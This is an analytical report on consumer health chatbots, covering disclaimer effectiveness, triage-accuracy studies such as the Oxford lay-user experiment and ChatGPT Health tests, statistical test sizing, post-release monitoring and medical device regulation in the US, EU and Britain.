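In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, some of the 620 participants saw a 77-word correction after reading a new misleading article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the criticisms of the theory. This warning reduced their agreement with the article by 0.36 standard deviations. A general explanation of AI's flaws reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two is too small to show which works better,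 but people who got both ended up with views close to those of people who had never read the misleading claims.

A chatbot can't easily copy this, because whoever wrote the correction already knew that the article was wrong. If a chatbot could detect that its answer was wrong, it could give a better one instead. But if a later review shows that a model wrongly reassured people about groin pain, the company can contact those users and explain the error. That message would resemble the correction much more than the footer does.

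Another approach is to encourage people to check the information themselves. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbot characters, which differed in warmth and formality. The character affected how often people used the source pages. Its effect on checking and on perceived risk depended on the person's health literacy, meaning their ability to find and understand health information. This deserves further study because a style that encourages one user to check may not work on another, but 57 people are too few to establish that the effect depends on health literacy.

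Degachi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who clicked on links made more accurate decisions. Careful people probably click more, so the links may explain only part of the improvement. The field is unsettled enough that two papers describe the same experiment differently. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues as showing that disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not alter trust, while Villavicencio and colleagues cite it as showing that such disclaimers can reduce over-trust. It would be best to read the original paper before relying on the experiment.

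### Why lower trust is the wrong target

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about their health and 1,000 of them get wrong advice. Without a notice, 80% follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong. A fixed notice makes people trust all the advice less, and the share who follow it falls to 70%. The notice therefore stops 100 people from following wrong advice and 900 from following right advice.

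| | No notice | Fixed notice | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow wrong advice (of 1,000) | 800 | 700 | 100 fewer |
| Follow right advice (of 9,000) | 7,200 | 6,300 | 900 fewer |

The notice stops nine people from following right advice for every one it stops from following wrong advice, and users are no better at telling the two apart. The ratio that Bo and colleagues use would be 1 both before the notice (80/80) and after it (70/70). A survey would still record lower trust, and the company might call the notice a success.

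Whether the notice does more good than harm depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose ignoring right advice causes 1 unit of harm. The notice then prevents as much harm as it causes if following wrong advice causes 9 units. If following wrong advice causes only 2 units, as it might with advice about sleep, the notice prevents 200 units of harm and causes 900. If following wrong advice causes 50 units, the notice prevents 5,000 and still causes 900.

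That last case is a strong argument for notices on serious topics only if ignoring right advice does little harm, and sometimes the right advice is to go to hospital tonight. Suppose 500 of the 9,000 right answers send people with dangerous conditions to hospital, and 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers tell people with equally dangerous conditions to stay at home. If the notice makes people ten percentage points less likely to follow the advice, 50 fewer people in the first group go to hospital, and at most ten more in the second group do. The notice does net harm among the sickest users because, in this example, the chatbot is usually right about them.

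A deployer can reduce this problem by writing a notice that casts doubt only on the chatbot's reassurance. "Cannot tell you it is safe to wait" weakens reassurance but not advice to call an ambulance, whereas "I am not a doctor" weakens both. No experiment described here has compared the two, but the first should do less harm overall wherever a missed illness is much worse than a needless visit.

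Making a fixed notice stronger does not help people tell right advice from wrong. If it cut the share of people who follow the advice from 80% to 40%, it would stop 400 people from following wrong advice and 3,600 from following right advice, still a ratio of one to nine. The ratio improves only if the warning appears more often on wrong answers or makes people check the advice. If an automatic check flagged 600 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 900 of the 9,000 right ones, and following fell by 30 percentage points on flagged answers, 180 people would be stopped from following wrong advice and 270 from following right advice, a ratio of one to one and a half. That would stop more people from following wrong advice than the original notice did, and fewer from following right advice. A check that flagged right and wrong answers at the same rate would bring the ratio back to one to nine.

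The same arithmetic limits how far the experimental results apply to real products. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues both used an AI that was wrong half the time, so people had many errors to catch. Suppose an expression of doubt makes people 15 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer and 5 points less likely to follow a right one. When half the answers are wrong, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises by 5 points (half of 15 minus half of 5). When a tenth are wrong, accuracy falls by 3 points (a tenth of 15 minus nine tenths of 5). A warning that helps in the laboratory could therefore do harm in a product that is usually right, even if people respond to it in the same way.

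In general, if q is the share of wrong answers, a notice pays off when

q × (fall in following wrong advice) × (cost of following it) > (1 − q) × (fall in following right advice) × (cost of ignoring it).

A developer can estimate q by having clinicians review answers, and can write down its own judgement of the harms. But nobody has measured how much less often real users follow correct and incorrect advice when they see a disclaimer.

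The formula treats everyone who ignores the advice the same way, but what they do instead matters a great deal. A user who distrusts the chatbot may phone a nurse, search the web, ask a friend or do nothing. A notice that names a nurse line could do far more good than one that reduces trust just as much but doesn't suggest another source of help.

### A trial for one product

A company with a working chatbot could measure those two falls by randomly assigning consenting users to one of three versions and keeping each person on the same version throughout.

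| Version | What the user sees with a health answer |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | The answer alone |
| Fixed notice | The same sentence every time |
| Specific warning | A sentence only when a separate check finds the answer doubtful, with the reason and what to do next |

All three versions would keep the same model, scope limits, emergency instructions and referrals, partly for safety and partly so that the trial measures what a notice adds to a referral. The company needs to know this because Reis found that most answers already recommend seeing a professional. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early.

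Clinicians who do not know which version a user had would then judge whether the advice was right and how urgently the person needed care. They should judge only the first health answer each user receives after joining, because a notice can change what people ask next, and later answers in the three groups may then differ for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, if the notice led cautious users to stop asking about chest pain, the remaining conversations would look safer even if the model's answers were no better.

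A week later, the company would ask whether each person waited, phoned someone, saw a doctor, or started or stopped a medicine. If users agree, medical records can confirm their replies and fill in for people who don't respond, including those too ill to answer, such as patients in intensive care. The main results for each version would be the percentage of people who followed right advice and the percentage who followed wrong advice. Users' trust ratings can go in an appendix.

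To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of people who follow wrong advice, the trial needs about 290 people who received wrong advice in each version. This assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Showing that the fall is ten points larger for wrong advice than for right advice takes about 320. If one answer in ten is wrong, each version needs 3,200 users, or 9,600 across the three versions. If only half of the users can be followed up, the company has to recruit about 19,000. Reading 9,600 conversations is a lot of work for clinicians, but a company of OpenAI's size can afford to pay them.

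Measuring health outcomes takes far more people than measuring behaviour, because serious harm is rare. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm after a delay in getting care, and a notice prevented a quarter of those cases, a trial would need about 220,000 users in each group to detect the difference. Only the largest companies or a health service could run that trial. A smaller deployer could measure behaviour and infer the effect on health.

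A separate test is needed to find out whether users stop reacting to a disclaimer once they are used to it. Some users could get the fixed notice from the first day and others only from the twelfth week. In that week both groups would see the same notice, but it would be new to only one of them. If that group reacts and the other doesn't, the effect has worn off. The groups may by then be asking different questions, so the clinicians would have to compare answers of similar urgency.

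Before the trial starts, the company should write down how much of a fall in following right advice it would accept in return for a fall in following wrong advice, separately for urgent and routine advice. It might accept that five people ignore sound advice about diet for each person who avoids a dangerous change of medicine, but refuse any measurable fall in the share who go to hospital when the chatbot tells them to. A fall in following wrong advice will usually come with some fall in following right advice, so without such a rule the company could present almost any result as favourable. If the fixed notice doesn't change how often people follow either right or wrong advice, the company can keep it for the sake of honesty, but should stop counting it as a safeguard.

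## Testing the chatbot with lay users before release

A company that can't rely on a disclaimer to protect users from bad answers needs to know how often its chatbot gives bad answers and what people do after reading them. It usually has an exam score instead. Developers routinely test new models on questions from medical licensing exams, and recent models answer nearly all of them correctly.

An exam question already contains the relevant facts, which a real user would have to pick out and report. A question about the sore calf might describe a 52-year-old woman on hormone tablets whose calf has been swollen since a long flight and who is now short of breath. It would leave out her new running shoes and bad night's sleep. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that in a benchmark, the examiner supplies this structure before the model gets the case. At home, the person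 types "my calf hurts" and the model has to find out the rest. Then the person has to pick out the recommendation and act on it. A model can get full marks on the exam even if both of these steps would go badly at home.

### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence on this gap comes from a University of Oxford experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had in mind, which the researchers compared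 with lists from four other doctors.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

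| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users | About the same as chatbot users |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at choosing where to go for care. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of less than about eight percentage points in the choice of care. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

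Correct information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, compared with about 95% of cases when they were given the whole scenario. The larger loss occurred when people left roughly half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

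Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. The first message left out important facts in 16 of them, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is typical of the bleeding around the brain that the scenario described. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache started. Even without that detail, the three symptoms can mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous.

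Tests without real users did not predict these failures. For some conditions, the models scored over 80% on exam questions, while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenarios right. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, more often than real people did. Their results also varied far too little: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts gave the same result, right or wrong. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to people's success. A company that tests only with simulated patients will therefore overestimate how well real users do on average and look for problems in the wrong scenarios.

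However, the participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone with real chest pain. The models are also old, and even alone they chose the right level of care only 56% of the time. Newer models should choose better, but these models could already name the condition almost every time in 2024. More medical knowledge therefore can't close the gap in naming conditions, though better questions and clearer replies might.

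### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, led from Mount Sinai in New York, began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Over three days, they collected 960 answers from the consumer website, which was running a version of GPT-5 mini, according to their log. They used 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as lab results, and varied the patient's race and gender, whether other people had played down the symptoms, and whether care was hard to reach. ChatGPT Health had to end each answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

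ChatGPT Health made the news for under-triaging 51.6% of emergencies, a figure based on 64 answers about two illnesses. It under-triaged 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. During peer review, the researchers added stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about them. It also told 65% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

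One scenario was similar to the sore calf example, with swelling after a long journey but no breathlessness. It was one of 12 scenarios for which the doctors accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 48 hours. ChatGPT Health recommended slower care in only two of its 384 answers to these scenarios.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a crisis message when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and it did so in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, the message appeared all 16 times when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also contained lab values and vital signs. A company that tested only prompts without lab values and vital signs would have missed this failure.

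The published review file records good objections from the journal's reviewers. One reviewer thought that real patients would not write like the prompts, and noted that 960 answers are not 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or gender hardly affects the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy prompts should make the task easier, so errors are probably more common in real use. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company updates the model continuously.

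The most thorough criticism is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), in which Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the 60 basic vignettes on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt. It was 50% when they rewrote the message as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they used the same rewritten message but made the models answer with a letter.

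All the free-text answers graded as under-triage told the patient to seek care that day, and many added "go to the emergency department if" followed by a test result or symptom. Two AI graders put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A doctor who audited a sample thought the advice was appropriate and disagreed that the asthma case needed the emergency department immediately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that claim after the second set of tests suggested the opposite.

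Neither 52% nor 17% is therefore a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but the asthma result still deserves attention. In one version, the patient had a raised carbon dioxide level, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. It recognised the textbook emergencies but did worse when someone was deteriorating and still looked fairly well, as Scott Winters describes himself during his weeks at home.

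### Two audits with alarming percentages

An audit in *BMJ Open* rated about half of 250 medical answers from chatbots as problematic. According to HealthDay (2026), Tiller and colleagues tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 and rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic. ScienceAlert reports that Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers problematic, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, and that the chatbots refused only two questions.

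Researchers wrote questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to push the chatbots towards misinformation (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often the chatbots get ordinary questions wrong. The researchers also didn't measure whether readers would have acted on the answers.

A study in *JAMA Network Open* tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 standard cases between January and December 2025. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers ran the study, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the facts. At the earlier stage of listing possible illnesses, the models failed more than 80% of the time. But 2 Minute Medicine notes that any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure, so a list with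 four of five plausible diseases was scored the same as a useless one. The gap between the stages still matters because a person asking a chatbot about a new symptom is at the early stage.

Newer models have improved on tests of this kind. On a benchmark that OpenAI built, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the company's version for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. In June, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context, both of which mattered in the Oxford experiment. Repeating that experiment with this model would show whether its users also make better decisions.

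### A procedure for testing

A company can combine the strengths of these studies in seven steps. Each step can fail without making the results look wrong, so the last column lists what to check.

| Step | How it fails | How the failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take scenarios from real use | Clinicians tidy up the messages | Test messages contain exact durations and few irrelevant details |
| Give them to lay participants | People paste the scenario into the chat | Their messages share whole sentences with the scenario |
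| Compare with ordinary search | Search pages now contain AI answers too | Control participants report reading an AI summary |
| Include long conversations | A script can't respond to the model | The model asks a question and the next message ignores it |
| Test groups at higher risk | A good average hides a bad result in a small group | The group's margin of error is wider than the difference that matters |
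| Retest after every update | Test questions have leaked into the training data | Scores rise on old scenarios but not on new ones |
| Monitor after release | Injured people do not report back | Complaints concern conversations that reviewers had passed |

Researchers have traditionally taken test scenarios from textbooks and similar sources, a method that *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* traces to a 2015 study with 45 cases. Messages from consenting users are better, and real incidents are another good source. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases that had reached regulators because of wrong triage, and the checker triaged 91% of them correctly. If staff or an AI rewrite the messages, a clinician should compare each new version with the original. In Fraile Navarro's study, a doctor rejected eight of 60 AI-written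 versions because they had changed the facts or the urgency.

**Participants and comparison.** The Oxford design is a good template. Showing participants the scenario first and hiding it before the chat opens would force them to describe it in their own words. Each group needs about 390 responses to detect a rise from 43% to 53% in correct choices. The company should collect that many per group for emergencies alone, because an average that includes colds and hay fever can hide a failure on emergencies. The search group remains the right comparison because it shows what people would do without the product. But AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024, so a company testing today should add a group that uses only an official health website.

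Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the patient's answers are written in advance, so the model can ask questions before testers score its advice. Testers should also introduce scenarios late in a long conversation, with the chatbot's memory switched on. To study use over several weeks, a company can follow the method of *More than Decision Support* (2026), which had patients keep diaries, share their chat transcripts and describe what their doctors had advised. This method is slow, but it can show what people do between conversations, which a scripted test can't.

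Groups at higher risk include people with epilepsy, people on blood thinners, and speakers of languages in which the model has had less testing. Among 600 participants, perhaps five or six will have epilepsy, so the company has to recruit such groups separately. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested Japanese messages and found that a model kept under-triaging urgent cases even after a change of settings had made its answers more consistent. A company can test for bias by changing only one detail about the patient. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) did this 630 times on three models, but with only one set of symptoms, from a single description of a headache.

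A chatbot needs retesting after a change to its system prompt as much as after a change of model. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues put instructions for clinician-style triage before the patient's message, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, the highest result in their paper, though from a single run. ChatGPT Health reached the general American public on 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than six months after Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. Automated tests are practical to run on every version and will catch things that break, but they don't predict what people will do, so a major change also calls for a new round of testing with lay participants.

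### How many tests are enough

Suppose a chatbot handles 60 emergency tests without missing one. If its true miss rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^60. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance is about 4.6%, so a chatbot that misses one emergency in 20 would still occasionally get a clean result. Statisticians usually rule out only rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. This gives a handy approximation:

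highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of tests

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 60 tests without a miss, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, at 95% confidence. To bring it down to 0.1%, the company needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 tests without a miss, or more if there is even one miss.

| Bound on the miss rate | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
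| 5% | 60 | About 95 |
| 1% | 300 | About 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 4,750 |

If 40 million people a day ask chatbots about health and one in 1,000 of them describes an emergency, chatbots with a 5% miss rate would miss 2,000 emergencies a day, while those with a 0.1% miss rate would miss 40.

Published tests are often far too small to show how often a chatbot misses emergencies. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker missed one. Missing none of five emergencies is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45% (calculated exactly, because an approximation would be too crude for so few tests), so these results can't show that either chatbot is safer than the symptom checker.

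Repeating a scenario doesn't help much either. ChatGPT Health gave 128 answers on textbook emergencies without a miss, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 3/128, or 2.3%, but only for those four illnesses, asked about in that way. As evidence about emergencies in general, the 128 answers are closer to four tests, and four tests without a miss allow a miss rate of up to 53%. The asthma result shows how much the choice of illness matters.

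A company can allow for this when it plans its tests. If it writes 300 emergency scenarios in ten versions each, and the results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the 3,000 tests by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 545 independent tests and a bound of 0.55%. Adding scenarios lowers the bound much faster than adding versions.

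Allowing no misses also makes the test hard to pass. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a miss, and even a chatbot that misses one emergency in 10,000 fails about a quarter of the time. The company should therefore decide beforehand how many misses it will accept, so that it isn't tempted to explain away the first one, and run enough tests to allow for that number.

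### Monitoring after release

No test set contains everything that users will type, so the company has to keep checking real conversations. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find emergencies, because if one health conversation in 1,000 describes an emergency, clinicians will find only about three in 3,000 conversations. An automatic filter can pick out conversations that mention warning signs such as breathlessness, and clinicians can read several hundred of those each week. They also need to read a random sample of the rest, because the filter will miss people who describe an emergency in mild words.

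A chatbot's rating of its own confidence is a poor way to choose which answers to review. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency, so a reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would have found none of the missed emergencies.

Testers can read a chatbot's answers to see what it recommended, but finding out what happened next is harder. The symptom checker Symptomate records the level of care it recommends and whether the user then intends to follow up, and *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 of its completed sessions from 2025. These data are useful, but they don't show whether users went on to seek care, and they leave out people who gave up halfway, perhaps because they felt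 too ill. Follow-up questions and medical records, which a trial of notices also needs, would help here. One study in the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* compared a triage tool's advice with the care patients used over the next 48 hours. The review found only four studies of such tools in primary care, and none of the tools used a language model.

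Monitoring protects users only if somebody can act on it. The company should set a limit in advance, such as a maximum weekly share of emergency conversations without an urgent referral, and name a person who can withdraw an update if the chatbot exceeds that limit. It also has to keep the previous version ready to run. After a withdrawal, the company should add the conversations that revealed the problem to the test set and promptly warn users who got dangerous advice, so that they can still see a doctor in time.

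## Checking whether the chatbot is legally a medical device

Medical device law applies to software as well as to pacemakers and scanners, so a company can need a regulator's permission to offer a chatbot even after testing it thoroughly. Whether the law applies to a particular product depends mainly on what the maker intends it for. The law covers an app sold for detecting skin cancer even if the app doesn't work, but may not cover a chatbot that diagnoses well if its maker offers it for writing emails.

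American lawyers call this purpose the intended use, and European lawyers call it the intended purpose. A statement such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is evidence of it. The statement can help keep a borderline product outside device law if the rest of the company's marketing and design is consistent with it, but it can't override an advertisement that invites people to find out what their symptoms mean.

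In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Makers generally have to register their devices, report injuries and, for riskier devices, get clearance or approval before selling them. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the outlet that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wants to be "the guinea pig". Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to argue that a chatbot is not a device.

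### How American law infers what a maker intends

FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. FDA applies this definition to each software function separately, so the same chatbot could be a device when it interprets symptoms but not when it writes poems.

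*Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4) sets out how to infer a company's intent. The rule looks for "objective intent", which outsiders can infer from evidence such as the company's words, the product's design or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. One such circumstance is that the company knows people use the product for a purpose "for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". This comes close to describing OpenAI, which counts the health messages it receives and publishes the totals.

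Under the rule, FDA will not infer that a firm intends a new use for its device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the device in that way. For example, a doctor who uses an approved heart monitor for an unapproved purpose doesn't change what its maker intends. This protection covers only devices that FDA has already authorised or has exempted from premarket notification. A general-purpose chatbot has no such authorisation, and lay users are not health care providers, so its maker can't rely on this protection.

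Under the rule, the maker's knowledge *may* show intent, but nothing in the text makes that knowledge enough to establish it by itself.

### Two exemptions that rarely fit

Companies often describe health software as a wellness product. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, sets two conditions for this category. The maker must intend the product "for only general wellness use", and the product must present a low risk.

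Wellness use includes help with sleep, weight, fitness or stress, without any mention of disease. It also includes promoting healthy habits that "may help" someone avoid a chronic disease such as type 2 diabetes, or live well with it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law treats these two kinds of software differently. Congress removed purely lifestyle software from the device definition in 2016. Software that mentions a chronic disease gets only enforcement discretion, which means FDA chooses not to apply the device rules to it. FDA could end that policy without Congress.

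The low-risk condition is easy for a chatbot to meet, because FDA had physical dangers in mind. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that needs regulatory controls to be safe. FDA does mention inaccuracy as a risk of software that records workouts, but accepts it where the maker makes no disease claims. The obstacle for a chatbot is the requirement that it be intended "only" for general wellness use, because someone who asks whether a sore calf can wait until Monday is not asking about a healthy lifestyle.

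A company that applied the guidance to a chatbot would also have an incentive to make its referrals worse. When a reading falls outside the normal wellness range, a wellness product may tell the user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. FDA wrote this for products such as smartwatches, where it makes some sense. A chatbot that followed it could write "you may wish to speak to a professional" but not "this could be a clot, so go to hospital tonight". The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products.

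The other exemption is for clinical decision support, which is software that helps someone decide about a patient's care. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | Consequence for a chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Reading a phone photograph of a rash for a medical purpose fails |
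| It displays or analyses medical information | Most health answers pass |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Answers for lay users fail |
| It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation | Answers for lay users fail, and so do answers without reasons |

FDA defines a health care professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification to provide care. A chatbot for the public therefore can't qualify as professional software, however carefully it explains its reasoning. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules when professional software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. Software could tell a nurse to "send this patient to the emergency department" under this policy, but the policy doesn't cover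 software that shows the same sentence to the patient.

For patients' software, FDA refers to its other existing policies, one of which is more helpful to chatbot makers. FDA's guidance on mobile medical apps, revised in 2022, lists functions that may be devices but that FDA does not intend to regulate for now. They include using a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. A chatbot that asks about swelling and breathlessness does something similar. But FDA had fixed checklists in mind, and a reviewer could read all of their outputs in advance. It is unclear whether FDA would treat a chatbot that can write anything the same way.

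### What FDA has said about general chatbots

In November 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that experts at the meeting raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and that one said some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The Congressional Research Service says the meeting raised questions about how to distinguish wellness products from devices. The advisers' concerns did not change the rules.

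In a television interview in January 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, named ChatGPT and Google as examples of products that only provide information, and said of them that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns.

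This shows how FDA was inclined to use its powers, but it is a poor guide to the law, because a maker can intend information, such as a recommendation to stay at home, for diagnosis. Makary also said, about wearable devices, that FDA didn't want people changing their medicines because of a screening tool or an estimate. Bowen Wan's parents allege that she changed hers with ChatGPT's help, without any measurement.

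On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). In it, the agency rates the risk of a function by what the function does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by what happens if somebody relies on a wrong output. In the sore calf example, what the chatbot does would seem fairly low-risk, but the consequence of relying on a wrong answer would seem severe.

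FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't explain which functions count as devices, which is what the maker of a general chatbot most needs to know. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out this omission. FDA acknowledges only that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare may not be the focus of its oversight. On the page introducing the paper, the agency says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

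Industry has asked FDA not to extend its reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help decide which chatbots are outside. For now, MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside FDA's purview, which is accurate as to FDA's practice.

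### The European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". The regulation defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in its clinical evaluation. This definition does not mention the manufacturer's knowledge of how people use the software.

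A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Regulation, excludes "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting" and software for lifestyle and well-being. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2012 in *Brain Products*, a dispute over a system for recording brain activity that its maker did not offer for medical use. The court held that such a product does not need certification as a medical device if its manufacturer did not intend it for medical purposes, even though hospitals use similar equipment to examine patients.

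A group of national regulators issued the main guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, and revised it in 2025. Its criteria include whether the software does more than store, transmit or perform a simple search of data, and whether the result is for the benefit of individual patients. A chatbot that uses a person's long flight, hormone tablets and swollen calf to give them advice does far more than a simple search, but it is a device only if it also has a medical purpose.

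Software that qualifies as a medical device gets a risk class under Rule 11 of the Regulation. Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Under the guidance, the class can be lower if the software contributes less to the decision. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses is class III, and software that helps with triage is class IIb. From class IIa upwards, an independent notified body has to certify the device. The European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation in December 2025, including to this rule, so a company should check the text in force. The EU AI Act adds further duties.

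### Britain, and why "not for diagnosis" can fail

Britain kept older European rules when it left the EU, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies them. The MHRA addressed chatbots by name early, in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), which described general-purpose language models as "unlikely to qualify as medical devices" if their developers make no medical claims. Models adapted or directed towards medical purposes are likely to qualify, as are those whose developers claim a medical use.

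MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) contains the clearest official statement on disclaimers. Although the guidance is for makers of AI scribes, which write up what a doctor and a patient say to each other, it applies the general legal definitions. MHRA says that general disclaimers, such as "this product is not for diagnosis", are "not acceptable" as proof that a product is not a device if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on websites, in sales presentations and in online advertisements.

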